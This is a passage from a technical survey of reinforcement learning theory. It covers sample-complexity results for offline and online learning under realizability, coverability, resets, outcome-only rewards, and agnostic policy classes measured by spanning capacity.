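If transitions are deterministic, full coverage and a class containing Q* suffice, because the targets then contain no noise from the next state. With random transitions, one option is to assume more about the data. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) assumes that no transition probability P(s′ | s, a) exceeds the share of s′ in the data by more than a constant factor, and that the data contain every action in every state reasonably often. Foster and colleagues' environments violate this assumption because some states lead to Z, which the data omit. A few samples from Z would show whether the reward there is 1/3 or 1.

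Xie and Jiang's algorithm compares the candidates two at a time. For candidates f and g, it rounds their values and groups together state-action pairs that have the same rounded value under f and the same rounded value under g. Fitted Q-iteration is stable in the class of functions that are constant on each group, and if f or g is Q*, this class contains Q* up to rounding. The algorithm scores f by its distance from its own Bellman update, averaged within groups, and outputs the function whose worst score against any other candidate is lowest. Since Q* is one of the candidates, every wrong function is compared with it, and that comparison reveals the error. Grouping by all the candidates at once would also keep Q* in the class, but with 100 rounded values and a million functions there could be 100^1,000,000 groups, compared with 10,000 for a pair.

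The algorithm needs on the order of C² · log(|F|/δ) / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) samples. With the numbers used above for fitted Q-iteration, that is about 1.7 × 10¹⁵, ten million times as many as fitted Q-iteration needs. It also makes a trillion comparisons for a million functions, so it is more practical for choosing among a few trained networks than for training one.

Zanette (2022), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, studies predicting the value of a given policy, keeping ordinary concentrability and measuring how badly completeness fails. A candidate function's Bellman update may lie partly outside the class, but the outside part shrinks to zero as the candidate approaches the correct function. If the size of this part is always at most a fraction β of the Bellman error, the corrected loss, which subtracts the best fit in the class, is at least 1 − β² times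 the squared Bellman error. For β < 1, incompleteness therefore multiplies the amount of data needed instead of adding an error that more data cannot remove. The loss can understate the squared error by a factor of about 5 when β = 0.9 and about 50 when β = 0.99. In the environments of Foster and colleagues, β is 1, and the corrected loss can be zero even for incorrect functions.

A third approach adds a class of candidate weights, one of which must be the ratio between the best policy's occupancy and the data distribution. Averaging the Bellman errors in the data with the correct weights gives the average error along the best policy. The errors are not squared, so completeness is not needed. Work that takes this approach, such as *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022), needs data on only one good policy, but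 it also adds a regularizer to the objective or assumes a gap. The correct weights can be hard to guess. In the planted-subset environments they reveal the subset, so the class would need exponentially many members.

### Maximum likelihood and pessimism

A learner with a correct model class needs none of these extra conditions. The algorithm of Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, has two steps:

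1. Find the model in M that makes the observed transitions most likely, and keep every model whose average log-likelihood is within a small tolerance of it.
2. For each policy, compute its lowest value in any of the remaining models, and output the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

The true model P* survives with high probability, so the pessimistic value of any policy is at most its real value. Let π be any policy to compete with. The output policy has at least as high a pessimistic value as π, so its real value is at least the pessimistic value of π. The loss compared with π is therefore at most the gap between the real and pessimistic values of π itself. Only errors on the states that π visits matter, which is why the data need to cover only that one policy. With known rewards, the loss is at most of order

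√(C_π · log(|M|/δ) / n) / (1 − γ)²

where C_π is the ratio for π alone. With C_π = 2, γ = 0.9 and a million models, about 340,000 samples (before constants) bring the loss down to 1, a tenth of the largest possible total. The guarantee holds for all policies π at once, including policies that depend on the whole history.

Structure in the model can weaken the coverage requirement further. Suppose a factored environment has 20 four-valued coordinates and two actions, the data are uniform, and π always visits the same state and plays the same action. The ordinary ratio is 2 × 4²⁰, about 2.2 trillion. Uehara and Sun replace it with the largest ratio for a single factor, which is 8 if each coordinate has one parent. Intuitively, the learner can predict a state it has never seen by combining parts it has seen. For small tables, though, the generic bound contains S²A instead of SA.

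The second step searches over all policies and all remaining models, which is usually intractable. Uehara and Sun also analyse a simpler method that samples models from a Bayesian posterior and improves the policy gradually, but its guarantee holds only on average over the prior.

### Counting the models in the hard families

Liu and colleagues' lower bound applies to every algorithm, including one that receives the full list of possible environments, even though their data cover the best policy. Uehara and Sun's guarantee still holds there, but log|M|, the logarithm of the number of possible environments, is very large. There are C(2m, m) ways to divide the 2m middle states into two groups of m and four choices for the rewards, which makes 4 · C(2m, m) environments. For a million middle states, log|M| is about 693,000, whereas the logarithm of the number of value functions is log 4, or about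 1.4.

The model-based bound therefore gives no guarantee until the dataset has more than a million samples. The lower bound rules out success only below about a thousand samples when Δ is small, and a learner that looks for repeated states succeeds with a few thousand. The planted-subset families are just as large, since log|M| again grows in proportion to S. They must be large because Chen and Jiang had already shown that full coverage and a small log|M| are enough for learning to succeed.

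The two kinds of class differ most when the designer knows more about the environment. Suppose there are only 1,000 possible ways to divide the million middle states, each chosen at random. Each sample that shows a middle state leading to s_A or s_B rules out about half of the remaining divisions, so about ten samples identify the right one. A sample of u or v then shows which group that action leads to, however small Δ is. The value class still consists of the same four functions and contains none of this information.

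## Environments that one data distribution can cover

Fitted Q-iteration finds a good policy when given a complete function class and a dataset that covers the occupancy of every policy. A learner that explores by itself starts without a dataset. Xie and colleagues proved that GOLF, the optimistic algorithm that tests squared Bellman errors, needs only polynomially many episodes if a data distribution with good coverage exists, even though GOLF isn't given that distribution.

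### Two ways to compute coverability

At each step of the episode, choose a distribution μ over state-action pairs and find the largest ratio of any policy's occupancy to μ. The coverability C is this largest ratio for the best choice of μ, taken at the worst step:

C = max over steps h of [ min over μ of max over π, s, a of dₕ^π(s, a) / μ(s, a) ]

where dₕ^π is the occupancy of policy π at step h. One can compute C without searching for μ. For each state-action pair, take the highest probability with which any policy visits it, and add up these best-case probabilities. The sum at the worst step equals C.

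In the two-step example from the start, a policy can reach state x with probability at most 1/2 and state y with certainty. At the second step, the best-case probabilities are 1/2 for each of the two actions in x and 1 for each of the two in y, which add up to 3. The best distribution gives the four pairs probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3. The policy that goes right and then left always ends at (y, left), where its ratio is 1/(1/3) = 3.

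To prove this, suppose μ achieves the ratio C. Then no policy visits a pair (s, a) with probability above C·μ(s, a). The shares in μ add up to 1, so the best-case probabilities add up to at most C. Conversely, if μ is proportional to the best-case probabilities, as in the example, then each share is the pair's best-case probability divided by the sum of all of them, so no ratio exceeds that sum.

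Suppose an environment has 10 hidden states and 4 actions, and the learner sees images that always reveal the hidden state. The best-case probability of an image is the best-case probability of its hidden state times the chance that this state produces the image. For each hidden state, these chances add up to 1 over all its images. Each of the 40 pairs of hidden state and action therefore contributes at most 1 to C, so C is at most 40, whether there are a thousand images or 2¹⁰⁰.

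For low-rank MDPs of rank d, C is at most d times the number of actions. For the secret-path family, C is exponential because each of the 2ᵈ lists of actions is a state that some policy reaches with certainty. A learner with a model class still succeeds there, so learning does not require small coverability.

### Why GOLF succeeds

With a complete class F, total reward of at most 1 and T episodes, the regret of GOLF is of order

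H√(C · T · log|F|)

up to logarithmic factors. With C = 40, H = 10 and a million functions, the learner comes within 0.1 of the best policy after about 5.5 million episodes, before constants and other logarithms. The dependence on C, T and log|F| is the best possible in general, because a one-step problem with A actions has C = A and its optimal regret is already √(AT log|F|).

For a fixed step of the episode, let dₜ(z) be the probability that the policy of round t visits the pair z, let Dₜ(z) be the sum of these probabilities over all earlier rounds, and let δₜ(z) be the Bellman error of the candidate chosen in round t. Optimism bounds the regret by the sum of dₜ(z)δₜ(z) over rounds, pairs and steps. The test on past data ensures that the sum of Dₜ(z)δₜ(z)² over pairs is at most of order β, the tolerance of the test, which grows like log|F|. The proof then has to bound the first sum using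 the bound on the second.

A pair that earlier policies rarely visited can have a large error that the test misses. A pair z is in its burn-in phase until Dₜ(z) reaches C·μ(z), where μ is the best covering distribution. Errors are at most 1, so the loss from z during this phase is at most the sum of its visit probabilities over those rounds. That sum is below C·μ(z) before the last round of the phase, and the last round adds at most C·μ(z), because no policy's occupancy exceeds this. Over all pairs, the total is at most 2C per step, or 80 in the image example, however long the learner runs and even if some pairs never leave the phase.

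**The change of measure.** For the other pairs, write dₜδₜ as the product of dₜ/√Dₜ and √Dₜ·δₜ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ dₜδₜ ≤ √(Σ dₜ²/Dₜ) · √(Σ Dₜδₜ²)

where the sums run over rounds and pairs. By the test, the second square root is at most of order √(βT).

A potential argument bounds the remaining sum, which is large when policies keep visiting pairs that earlier policies rarely visited. For a single pair, dₜ²/Dₜ is at most dₜ/Dₜ times the largest probability with which any policy visits the pair. If every policy visited the pair with the same probability p, then dₜ/Dₜ would be about p/(tp) = 1/t, and these ratios would sum to about log T. The same bound holds up to a constant for any sequence of policies once the pair is no longer new. Summing the largest visit probabilities over all pairs gives C, so the first square root is at most of order √(C log T). Multiplying the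 two square roots and summing over the H steps gives the regret bound.

### Noise that the learner cannot influence

In an exogenous block MDP, the hidden state has two parts. The endogenous part depends on the learner's actions and determines the rewards, while the exogenous part evolves independently of the actions and the endogenous part. For example, a robot's position is endogenous, while the weather outside the window and the people walking past are exogenous. Each observation reveals both parts, but the learner doesn't know which features of the observation matter.

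The exogenous part may have an enormous number of values, and the learner's behaviour can correlate it with the endogenous part. A robot that turns left whenever the lamp is on will be in the left room mostly when the lamp is on. Each such rule produces a different distribution of observations, so the Bellman rank and the Bellman-Eluder dimension can grow without limit.

Exogenous noise does not increase coverability. Once the noise for a whole episode is fixed, a policy that reacts to it behaves like an ordinary policy on the endogenous part. It therefore reaches an endogenous state s with probability at most p, the highest probability with which any endogenous policy reaches s. The probability of reaching s together with a noise value ξ is then at most p times the probability of ξ, and summing over ξ gives p again. With S endogenous states and A actions, the coverability coefficient C is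 at most SA.

GOLF therefore has a regret bound for these problems that depends on SA but not on the number of noise values. Earlier results needed deterministic endogenous dynamics or strong restrictions on how the observations arise. Deterministic dynamics remain a common assumption, for example in *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025), which learns the endogenous state from recordings without actions. But GOLF's bound needs a complete value class. A designer usually has a list of candidate decoders, functions that map an image to an endogenous state, and nobody knows how to turn one into a complete value class. A wrong decoder might output the lamp's state instead of the room's, and functions that depend on the lamp can destroy completeness. Xie and colleagues call their bound a "luckiness" guarantee for this reason.

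Exogenous variables can also be the main thing to learn. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) studies problems in which these variables account for most of the randomness. The leading terms of its regret bounds depend only on the size of the exogenous state space, and a matching lower bound shows that this dependence is unavoidable.

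### Why the test must square the errors

Xie and colleagues give an exogenous block MDP with coverability at most 6 and a complete class of d functions. On this problem, OLIVE, which tests average errors, needs a number of episodes proportional to d.

Suppose each episode starts with d random coin flips, which remain visible. The learner can then go to room x or room y, which each give a reward of 1/2, or to room z, which gives 3/4. Candidate j predicts a reward of 1 in x and 0 in y if coin j shows heads, and the reverse if it shows tails. Its prediction for z is correct. Its policy goes to x on heads and y on tails, always with a predicted reward of 1, so an optimistic learner prefers it to Q*.

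On data from its own policy, candidate j always has an error of +1/2. On data from candidate k's policy, coin j is unrelated to the room, so the error is +1/2 or −1/2 with equal probability and averages 0. The matrix of average errors has 1/2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so its rank is d, and OLIVE discards one candidate per round. Each wrong candidate has a squared error of 1/4 on data from any wrong candidate's policy, so GOLF discards all the wrong candidates together, after a number of episodes that grows like log d. Coverability is only 3. With a million coins, OLIVE needs about a million rounds, while log d is about 14.

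In the proof for GOLF, the sum of Dₜδₜ² controls the error at every state-action pair, because no term can be negative. Without the square, errors at different pairs can cancel on the old data but add up on the new data.

One could try to repair the Bellman-Eluder dimension by replacing the average errors on old data with squared ones. This still gives the wrong rate, because the dimension counts how often a new policy reveals an error above a threshold and ignores how large the error is at individual pairs. Compare two problems:

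- A single choice among 100 actions, 99 of which pay 1 with probability 0.50 and one with probability 0.51.
- A problem in which 1% of episodes lead to a state with 100 actions, one of which pays 1. The other episodes end without a reward.

The squared dimension is about 100 in both problems at a threshold just below 0.01. In the first problem, the learner needs about 10,000 tries per action to notice an advantage of 0.01, so it plays about a million episodes and loses 0.01 in each, or 10,000 in total. In the second, one try of each action is enough. The learner reaches the rare state about once in 100 episodes, so it needs at most about 10,000 episodes, with a total loss of about 100. Coverability does differ between the problems, at 100 in the first and 0.99 + 100 × 0.01 = 1.99 in the second.

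Xie and colleagues propose the sequential extrapolation coefficient, a measure that covers both kinds of structure. For each round, it divides the squared average error on the new policy's data by the sum of squared errors on the old data, or by 1 if that sum is less than 1. It then adds up these ratios over all rounds for the worst possible sequence. The coefficient is at most of order C log T, and it is small whenever the Bellman-Eluder dimension is small. GOLF's regret bound also holds with the coefficient in place of C.

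### Weaker coverage fails online

An offline learner with a correct model class only needs data that cover one good policy. The corresponding condition for online learning would be that some distribution covers the best policy. Every environment satisfies this condition, even the tree with one good leaf, because the best policy's own occupancy covers it with a ratio of 1.

Another candidate condition requires the data to cover Bellman errors instead of states. For every function in F and every policy, the function's squared Bellman error under that policy, summed over the steps, must be at most C′ times its summed squared Bellman error on the covering data. If F is complete, data that meet this condition are enough for offline learning, but Xie and colleagues prove that the existence of such data is not enough for online learning.

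Their example is again a binary tree with one rewarding leaf, and F contains functions that equal 1 at one state-action pair per step and 0 elsewhere. The class is complete. If the covering data come from the best path, any function other than Q* has a squared error of 1 somewhere on that path, and no policy can produce a summed error above H, so C′ is at most H. The learner still has to search a number of leaves exponential in H, because it can't collect data from the best path until it has found that path. The proof relies on the condition requiring coverage only on average across steps. Xie and colleagues don't know whether requiring it at every step would make efficient learning possible.

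### Can a learner do without completeness?

In 2022, it was an open question whether small coverability and a class containing Q* are enough by themselves. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) conjecture in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* that they are not, citing the offline lower bound with planted states, where good coverage and a class of two functions did not suffice.

The analogy is imperfect because a learner that can act solves the basic planted-state problem easily, so a proof would need a different construction. On the other hand, neither standard test works. Testing average errors doesn't require completeness, but it fails in the coin example. Testing squared errors works under coverability, but estimating them from ordinary episodes normally requires completeness. The question appears to be open. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with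 General Function Approximation* (He and Zhou, May 2026) still assumes completeness when transitions are random.

A realizable model class M avoids the problem, because the designer can derive complete value and helper classes from it. With these classes, GOLF has regret of order H√(C·T·log|M|). But M must also describe the exogenous part of each observation, such as the weather outside the robot's window.

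GLOW, which Philip Amortila, Dylan Foster and others published in 2024, relies on an intermediate assumption. According to Mhammedi and colleagues, it replaces completeness with weight-function realizability, the assumption that a second class contains the right density ratios between occupancies. The learner can use these ratios to reweight old data to look like a new policy's data, and then average the Bellman errors without squaring them. In the coin example, suppose the old data contain rooms x and y equally often, whatever the coins show. The ratio for policy j is 2 in the room that coin j points to and 0 in the other. The weighted average error of candidate j is then 1/2, so the errors no longer cancel. The learner does not have to model the images, but the ratios depend on how the environment behaves, and a designer may find them hard to guess.

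### Returning to visited states

Some learners train in a simulator that can restore any state they have already visited. This access is weaker than a generator. Mhammedi and colleagues show that it makes completeness unnecessary. Their algorithm, SimGolf, changes only how GOLF tests its candidates:

1. Play the policy of the most optimistic remaining candidate for one episode.
2. Return to each state visited in the episode, repeat the action taken there K times, and record the K rewards and next states.
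3. For each candidate, average the K resulting targets, and compare this average with the candidate's value at the visited pair.
4. Discard the candidates whose squared differences, summed over all episodes so far, exceed a tolerance at some step.

The expected squared difference equals the squared Bellman error plus 1/K times the variance of the target. In the two-step example, 100 samples reduce the spurious loss of Q* from 0.04 to 0.0004. SimGolf sets K in proportion to the number of episodes in the first step of the procedure, which keeps the accumulated noise below the tolerance. The learner measures each Bellman update directly, so no helper class has to contain the updates, and the same K samples can be used for all candidates.

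With rewards of at most 1 per step, SimGolf needs on the order of

H⁵C² · log|F| / ε⁴

episodes. For C = 40, H = 10, a million functions and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible total, that is about 2.2 billion, or 400 times GOLF's figure for the same relative accuracy. The final policy runs without a simulator.

For exogenous block MDPs, a list of decoders that contains the correct one now suffices. This was the first guarantee for general exogenous block MDPs. The value class pairs every decoder in the list with every table of values for endogenous states and actions. It contains Q* because Q* depends on the observation only through the endogenous state. If the conjecture of Mhammedi and colleagues is right, some problems would be solvable with resets but not without them.

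Resets can help less when the learner has only a class of policies. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (2026) studies learners that can start episodes from an exploratory distribution. Under one of the paper's coverage conditions, a class that contains the best policy brings no benefit unless it is also closed under policy improvement.

SimGolf, like OLIVE and GOLF, has to search the whole class for the most optimistic candidate. Mhammedi and colleagues avoid this search with a second algorithm, RVFS (recursive value function search). It keeps a list of informative state-action pairs for each step and works backwards through the episode. Before it fits the values for a step, it runs its current policy from the listed pairs and checks whether the later value estimates are accurate in the states it reaches. If a check fails, it adds the pair where it failed to the list,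 refits the later steps and starts again. If all checks pass, it fits the step by ordinary regression on the rewards that follow. The computation reduces to convex optimization over the value class.

RVFS needs stronger assumptions. Some distribution must cover the next states of every transition, not only the occupancies of policies, a condition called pushforward coverability. In addition, either the function classes contain the optimal state values and the best policy, and there is a gap between the best and second-best actions, or the classes contain the state values of all policies and every policy that acts greedily on those values. The number of episodes is of order C⁸H²³A/ε¹³, where C is now the pushforward coefficient. For C = H = 10, A = 4 and ε = 1, this is 4 × 10³¹, so the bound establishes only that the number of episodes grows polynomially.

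Exogenous noise satisfies the first assumption if it is only weakly correlated over time. Suppose the noise consists of 1,000 lamps, each on or off with equal probability. If the lamps are set at random at every step, correlation between steps adds nothing to the coefficient. If they keep their setting for the whole episode, each setting is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely to follow itself as it would be if the steps were independent, and the guarantee becomes useless. For weakly correlated noise, a variant of RVFS needs no gap. It rounds its value estimates to a grid with a random offset, so small errors caused by the noise are unlikely to change the chosen action.

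A model-based learner can also plan with any computationally efficient algorithm for this setting, because it can reset its fitted model to any state without collecting more data. RVFS resembles AlphaZero, the game-playing program that combines tree search with a learned value function, but adds an explicit check for states where the value function is unreliable.

### Rewards seen only at the end of an episode

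In many applications the learner sees only one number, after the episode ends, such as a patient's outcome after a course of treatment. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that coverability is still enough for sample-efficient learning in this setting. The learner has a value class F, a class of candidate reward functions, and a helper class that contains the Bellman update of every f in F under every candidate reward function.

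In each round, the learner picks the value function f and the reward function R together to maximize a multiple of the reward that f predicts at the start, minus the corrected squared Bellman loss of f under R, minus the squared error of R in predicting the observed total rewards. It then runs H episodes. In episode h, it follows the policy of f for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest. These switches help the learner divide the total reward among the steps. The number of episodes needed is of order C·H³/ε² times the logarithm of the class sizes, which is H times as many as GOLF needs when it observes every reward.

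Fitting the reward function first and exploring afterwards can fail completely. Suppose an episode has two steps, and the learner has only ever played a₁ and then b₁, for a total reward of 0.5. One reward function assigns 0.5 to a₁, 0 to b₁ and 0.5 to the untried action b₂. Another assigns 0.1 to a₁, 0.4 to b₁ and 0 to every other action. Both fit the data perfectly. If the fitting step returns the second function, the learner keeps playing a₁ and b₁, and the new data always fit that function. Choosing f and R together also applies optimism to the reward function, so the learner tries b₂.

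Some problems become much harder when the learner sees only the total reward of each episode. Chen, Jia and colleagues construct one with two steps, known transitions and a reward that is a simple function of d features. Learning it takes about d²/ε² episodes if the learner sees each reward, but exponentially many in d if it sees only the total. Since their algorithm succeeds when coverability is small, coverability must be exponentially large in this problem.

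When transitions are deterministic, completeness is unnecessary. The optimal value of an action then equals its expected reward plus the optimal value of the next state, with no averaging over next states. The total reward of an episode is therefore, on average, the sum over steps of Q*(sₕ, aₕ) − V*(sₕ₊₁), where V* is the value of the best action in a state. Each candidate f predicts the total by the same formula, with f in place of Q*, and the learner can test this prediction by ordinary regression on the observed totals. The answer to the open question is therefore yes for deterministic transitions, even for learners that see only the total.

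The two-step example shows why the argument does not extend further. If the learner goes right twice, the formula gives 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.3, the true total. Going left leads to x or y at random. If the learner then acts optimally, the formula gives 0.4 in both cases, but the true total is 0.6 after x and 0.2 after y. So even the correct value function has a prediction error, and its size depends on the candidate, as in the double-sampling problem.

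He and Zhou find the same division under a privacy constraint, which requires that changing one user's episode hardly affects what the algorithm does for anyone else. Their learner updates its policy only once per batch of episodes and chooses the new value function at random, favouring those with high scores. It needs completeness when transitions are random, but only realizability when they are deterministic and the only reward comes at the end of the episode. Privacy adds a term of order T^(3/5) to the regret over T episodes.

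## Learning within a class of policies

Most of the guarantees so far require a class that contains Q* or the true model. In agnostic policy learning, the designer supplies only a class Π of policies, such as all neural networks of one architecture that map an image to an action. The learner must find a policy whose value is within ε of that of the best policy in Π, which need not be optimal for the environment.

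Any value class yields a policy class, because choosing the highest-valued actions under each function gives a policy, but a policy class doesn't yield a value class. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* that a good policy can also be much simpler than the optimal value function. For example, "brake when the car in front is close" is a short rule, but the value of braking depends on the traffic for the rest of the trip.

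### Importance sampling

The simplest method is to run each policy in Π about 1/ε² times and keep the best, which takes |Π|/ε² episodes. Importance sampling instead evaluates all the policies on the same data. The learner plays uniformly random actions for n episodes. To estimate the value of a policy π, it adds up the rewards from the episodes in which every action is the one π would have chosen, then multiplies the sum by Aᴴ/n, where A is the number of actions.

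In the two-step example from the start, random play agrees with the best policy in a quarter of the episodes. Half of these end in x with a reward of 0.6 and half in y with 0.2, so the kept rewards add up to about 0.4 × n/4. Multiplying by 4/n gives 0.4, the policy's true value.

The estimate is correct on average but noisy. An episode agrees with π with probability 1/Aᴴ and is then weighted by Aᴴ, so the variance of one episode's contribution can be as large as Aᴴ if the total reward is at most 1. The learner therefore needs about Aᴴ · log|Π|/ε² episodes. With two actions, ε = 0.1 and a million policies, it needs about 1.4 million episodes for 10 steps, compared with 100 million for running every policy separately. For 20 steps it needs about 1.4 billion, so running every policy separately takes fewer episodes.

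A learner can also ignore Π and treat the environment as a table of S states. In the worst case, no method does better than whichever of these three needs the fewest samples, because for some classes even a learner with a generator needs on the order of min(Aᴴ, |Π|, SA)/ε² samples.

### Spanning capacity

Some large classes are much easier. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and 50,000 possible states at each of 20 steps. Each policy plays 0 everywhere except in one state, where it plays 1. The class has a million policies, but none of them plays 1 more than once in an episode.

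The learner can exploit this by picking one of 21 policies at random before each episode. One policy always plays 0, and each of the other 20 plays 1 at a different step, whatever the state, and 0 at all other steps. Any sequence of actions that a policy in Π can produce now has probability 1/21 instead of 1/2²⁰, so the weight of a matching episode falls from about a million to 21. The learner then needs about 29,000 episodes instead of 1.4 billion.

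Jia and colleagues define a measure of this kind of simplicity that depends only on the policy class Π. Their measure, the spanning capacity (written C_span here), is the number of state-action pairs that the policies in Π can together reach at one step of a deterministic environment, maximised over all such environments and steps.

In a deterministic environment, the sequence of actions determines the path. For the class with one exception, the number of reachable pairs at step H is therefore at most the number of sequences with at most one 1, which is H + 1. A branching environment in which every sequence leads to a different state reaches this bound, so C_span = H + 1, or 21 here. If the policies may deviate from the default in up to two states, the count for 20 steps is 1 + 20 + 190 = 211. The capacity never exceeds the number of policies, and it is at most A when an episode has one step.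 If Π contains every sequence of fixed actions, the capacity is Aᴴ, as in the tree with one good leaf.

Spanning capacity is also the largest value that coverability can take in any environment when only policies in Π are considered. Each state-action pair has a highest probability of being reached by a policy in Π, and coverability is the sum of these probabilities at the step where that sum is largest. In a deterministic environment each probability is 0 or 1, so the sum is the number of pairs that policies in Π can reach at that step.

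Randomness can't make the sum larger. We can draw the starting state, and one next state for every state-action pair, before the episode begins. Each draw gives a deterministic environment, in which the policies in Π together reach at most C_span pairs at any step. A policy's probability of reaching a pair is the fraction of draws in which it does so, which is at most the fraction in which some policy in Π does. The sum of the highest probabilities is therefore at most the average number of reachable pairs, which is at most C_span.

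### With a generator

The same idea gives an algorithm, a version of the trajectory-tree method that Kearns and colleagues published in 1999. The learner builds one random deterministic environment at a time by asking the generator for a single reward and next state at every pair that some policy in Π reaches. It then computes the return of every policy in this small environment without further data, and averages the returns over about log|Π|/ε² such environments. Each takes at most H · C_span queries, so the total is of order

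H · C_span · log|Π| / ε²

For the class with one exception, this is about 580,000 queries. The learner queries only states it has already reached, so a local simulator is enough.

Jia and colleagues also prove that every learner with a generator needs at least on the order of C_span/ε² samples. Their proof uses the deterministic environment that attains the capacity, with a slightly higher reward at one of its C_span state-action pairs. Finding that pair is a bandit problem with C_span options. With a generator, spanning capacity therefore determines the sample complexity of every policy class up to a factor of H · log|Π|.

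This is a problem for many commonly used policy classes. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) reports that the capacity of linear policies is exponentially large. A neural network class that contains every linear policy has at least the same capacity.

### In ordinary episodes

The tree method needs to try different actions from the same state. If transitions are deterministic, a learner without a generator can do this by replaying its earlier actions, and the same bounds hold. When transitions are random and there are very many states, the learner may never see a state twice.

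Jia and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Each episode starts in one of 2²ᴴ combination locks, chosen at random. In a planted fraction ε of the locks, following the best policy π* gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and any deviation lowers that probability to 1/2. In all the other locks, the reward is 1 with probability 1/2 whatever the learner does. The states look the same to the learner whether or not it has made a mistake. With 20 steps there are about a trillion locks, so the learner can't return to one to compare two sequences of actions. The policies in the class also differ from one another on so many states that testing one gives little information about the rest, so the learner has to test them more or less one at a time.

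For each whole number ℓ from 2 to H, and ε in a suitable range, there is a class of about 1/ε^ℓ policies on which any learner needs at least on the order of

min(1/ε^ℓ, 2^(H/3))

episodes, although C_span is at most of order H^(4ℓ+2). The proof that such classes exist is probabilistic, and Jia and colleagues leave an explicit construction open.

With a generator, halving ε quadruples the number of samples needed for every class. Here it can multiply that number by 2^ℓ, which is 1,024 for ℓ = 10. A bound polynomial in C_span, H, log|Π| and 1/ε would contain one fixed power of 1/ε, say the k-th, for all classes. No such bound can hold, because if ℓ is larger than k and ε shrinks like 2^(−√H), the capacity is still polynomial in H while 1/ε^ℓ outgrows the bound.

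### The sunflower condition

The class with one exception is easy in ordinary episodes because 21 policies can reproduce almost everything the class can do. The sunflower condition generalises this. A class Π is a (K, D)-sunflower if there is a core of K policies and, for each π in Π, a set of at most D states, called petals, that satisfy the following condition. Any stretch of an episode that π can produce must either pass through one of π's petals after the stretch's first state or be one that a core policy could also produce. The class with one exception is an (H + 1, 1)-sunflower, and each policy's only petal is its exceptional state.

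Jia and colleagues' algorithm, POPLER, uses the condition in two phases:

1. It runs random core policies and looks for petals that some policy in Π reaches with probability of at least about ε/D. For each petal it finds, it collects more data by first going there and then switching to a random core policy.
2. For each π, it builds a small model with one node for each petal of π, plus a start and an end. It estimates the probabilities and rewards of moving between nodes by importance sampling, and computes the value of π from the model.

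Importance sampling needs relatively few samples here because π behaves like a core policy between petals, so the weights are at most K. In the first phase, each petal found at a step adds about ε/D to a sum that can't exceed the spanning capacity C_span, so the phase finds at most about D · C_span/ε petals per step. Petals that are rarely reached can be ignored, since together they change a policy's value by only about ε.

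The number of episodes is of order

(1/ε² + H · D⁶ · C_span/ε⁴) · K² · log|Π|

up to logarithmic factors. For the class with one exception this is about 26 billion, against 29,000 for the method designed for that class, so the bound is useful mainly as proof that polynomially many episodes are enough. Small K and D don't suffice without a small capacity. In a binary tree, take one policy per leaf that follows the path to its leaf and plays 0 elsewhere. This class is a (1, H)-sunflower, but its capacity is 2ᴴ.

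Whether the sunflower condition is necessary is unknown. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis, asks whether spanning capacity alone gives a weaker, quasi-polynomial guarantee of the form

ε^(−O(log C_span)) · poly(H, log|Π|)

The lower bound above is compatible with this, since ℓ there grows no faster than log C_span. The thesis suggests that a learner might discover a suitable core and petals for the environment at hand instead of fixing them in advance. *Question 5.1 on Online Agnostic Policy Learning* reported the problem open as of March 2026. It also states a polynomial bound for classes in which the rule for each step can be chosen independently, with the proof in an unpublished supplement. If that is right, the difficulty lies in classes whose policies share parameters across steps, as when one neural network chooses actions at every step.

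### Stronger access to the environment

Spanning capacity describes the worst environment, but the actual one may be much simpler. Jia and colleagues asked whether the number of samples needed by a learner with a generator could depend on the coverability of its actual environment rather than on spanning capacity. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that it can't, using an example where the coverability is 2 but a learner needs 2^Ω(H) samples.

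Their environment is a combination lock that the learner observes as images. At each step after the first, 2ᴴ images mean that it is still on the right path and 2²ᴴ mean that it has made a mistake, but the learner doesn't know which are which. With 20 steps, a randomly chosen image belongs to the right path about one time in a million, so a generator that can start anywhere helps little. SimGolf, the value-based algorithm that resets to visited states, succeeds when coverability is small and its class contains Q*. Here such a class would have to allow for every way of dividing the images into right and wrong, so the logarithm of its size, which enters SimGolf's bound, is exponential in H.

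In another form of access, the learner can start episodes from a distribution μ that covers the states well. Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), published in 2003, uses μ to choose a rule for each step, working backwards from the last. At each step it starts from μ and picks the rule in the class that earns the most reward when followed by the rules already chosen for later steps. It needs polynomially many episodes if the class is policy complete, meaning that for any choice of later rules the class contains the best rule for the current step.

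The table shows how the sample complexity depends on H. "Strong" coverage means μ covers the next states of every transition, not only the states that policies visit.

| Access | Policy-complete class | Class with the optimal policy | Any class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, small coverability | exponential in H | exponential in H | exponential in H |
| Starts from μ, ordinary coverage | polynomial | exponential in H | exponential in H |
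| Starts from μ, strong coverage | polynomial | exponential in √H | exponential in H |
| Starts from μ and returns to visited states, strong coverage, block MDPs | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |

For arbitrary classes, Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove the lower bound for starts from μ by including states that no policy can reach, much like the over-coverage in the offline lower bound. μ puts a quarter of its mass on the correct path of a combination lock, a quarter on an unreachable copy of that path with the final reward reversed, and half on states with an average reward of 1/2. The correct sequence of actions receives 1 on the path and 0 on the copy, so its average reward is 1/2, the same as for every other sequence.

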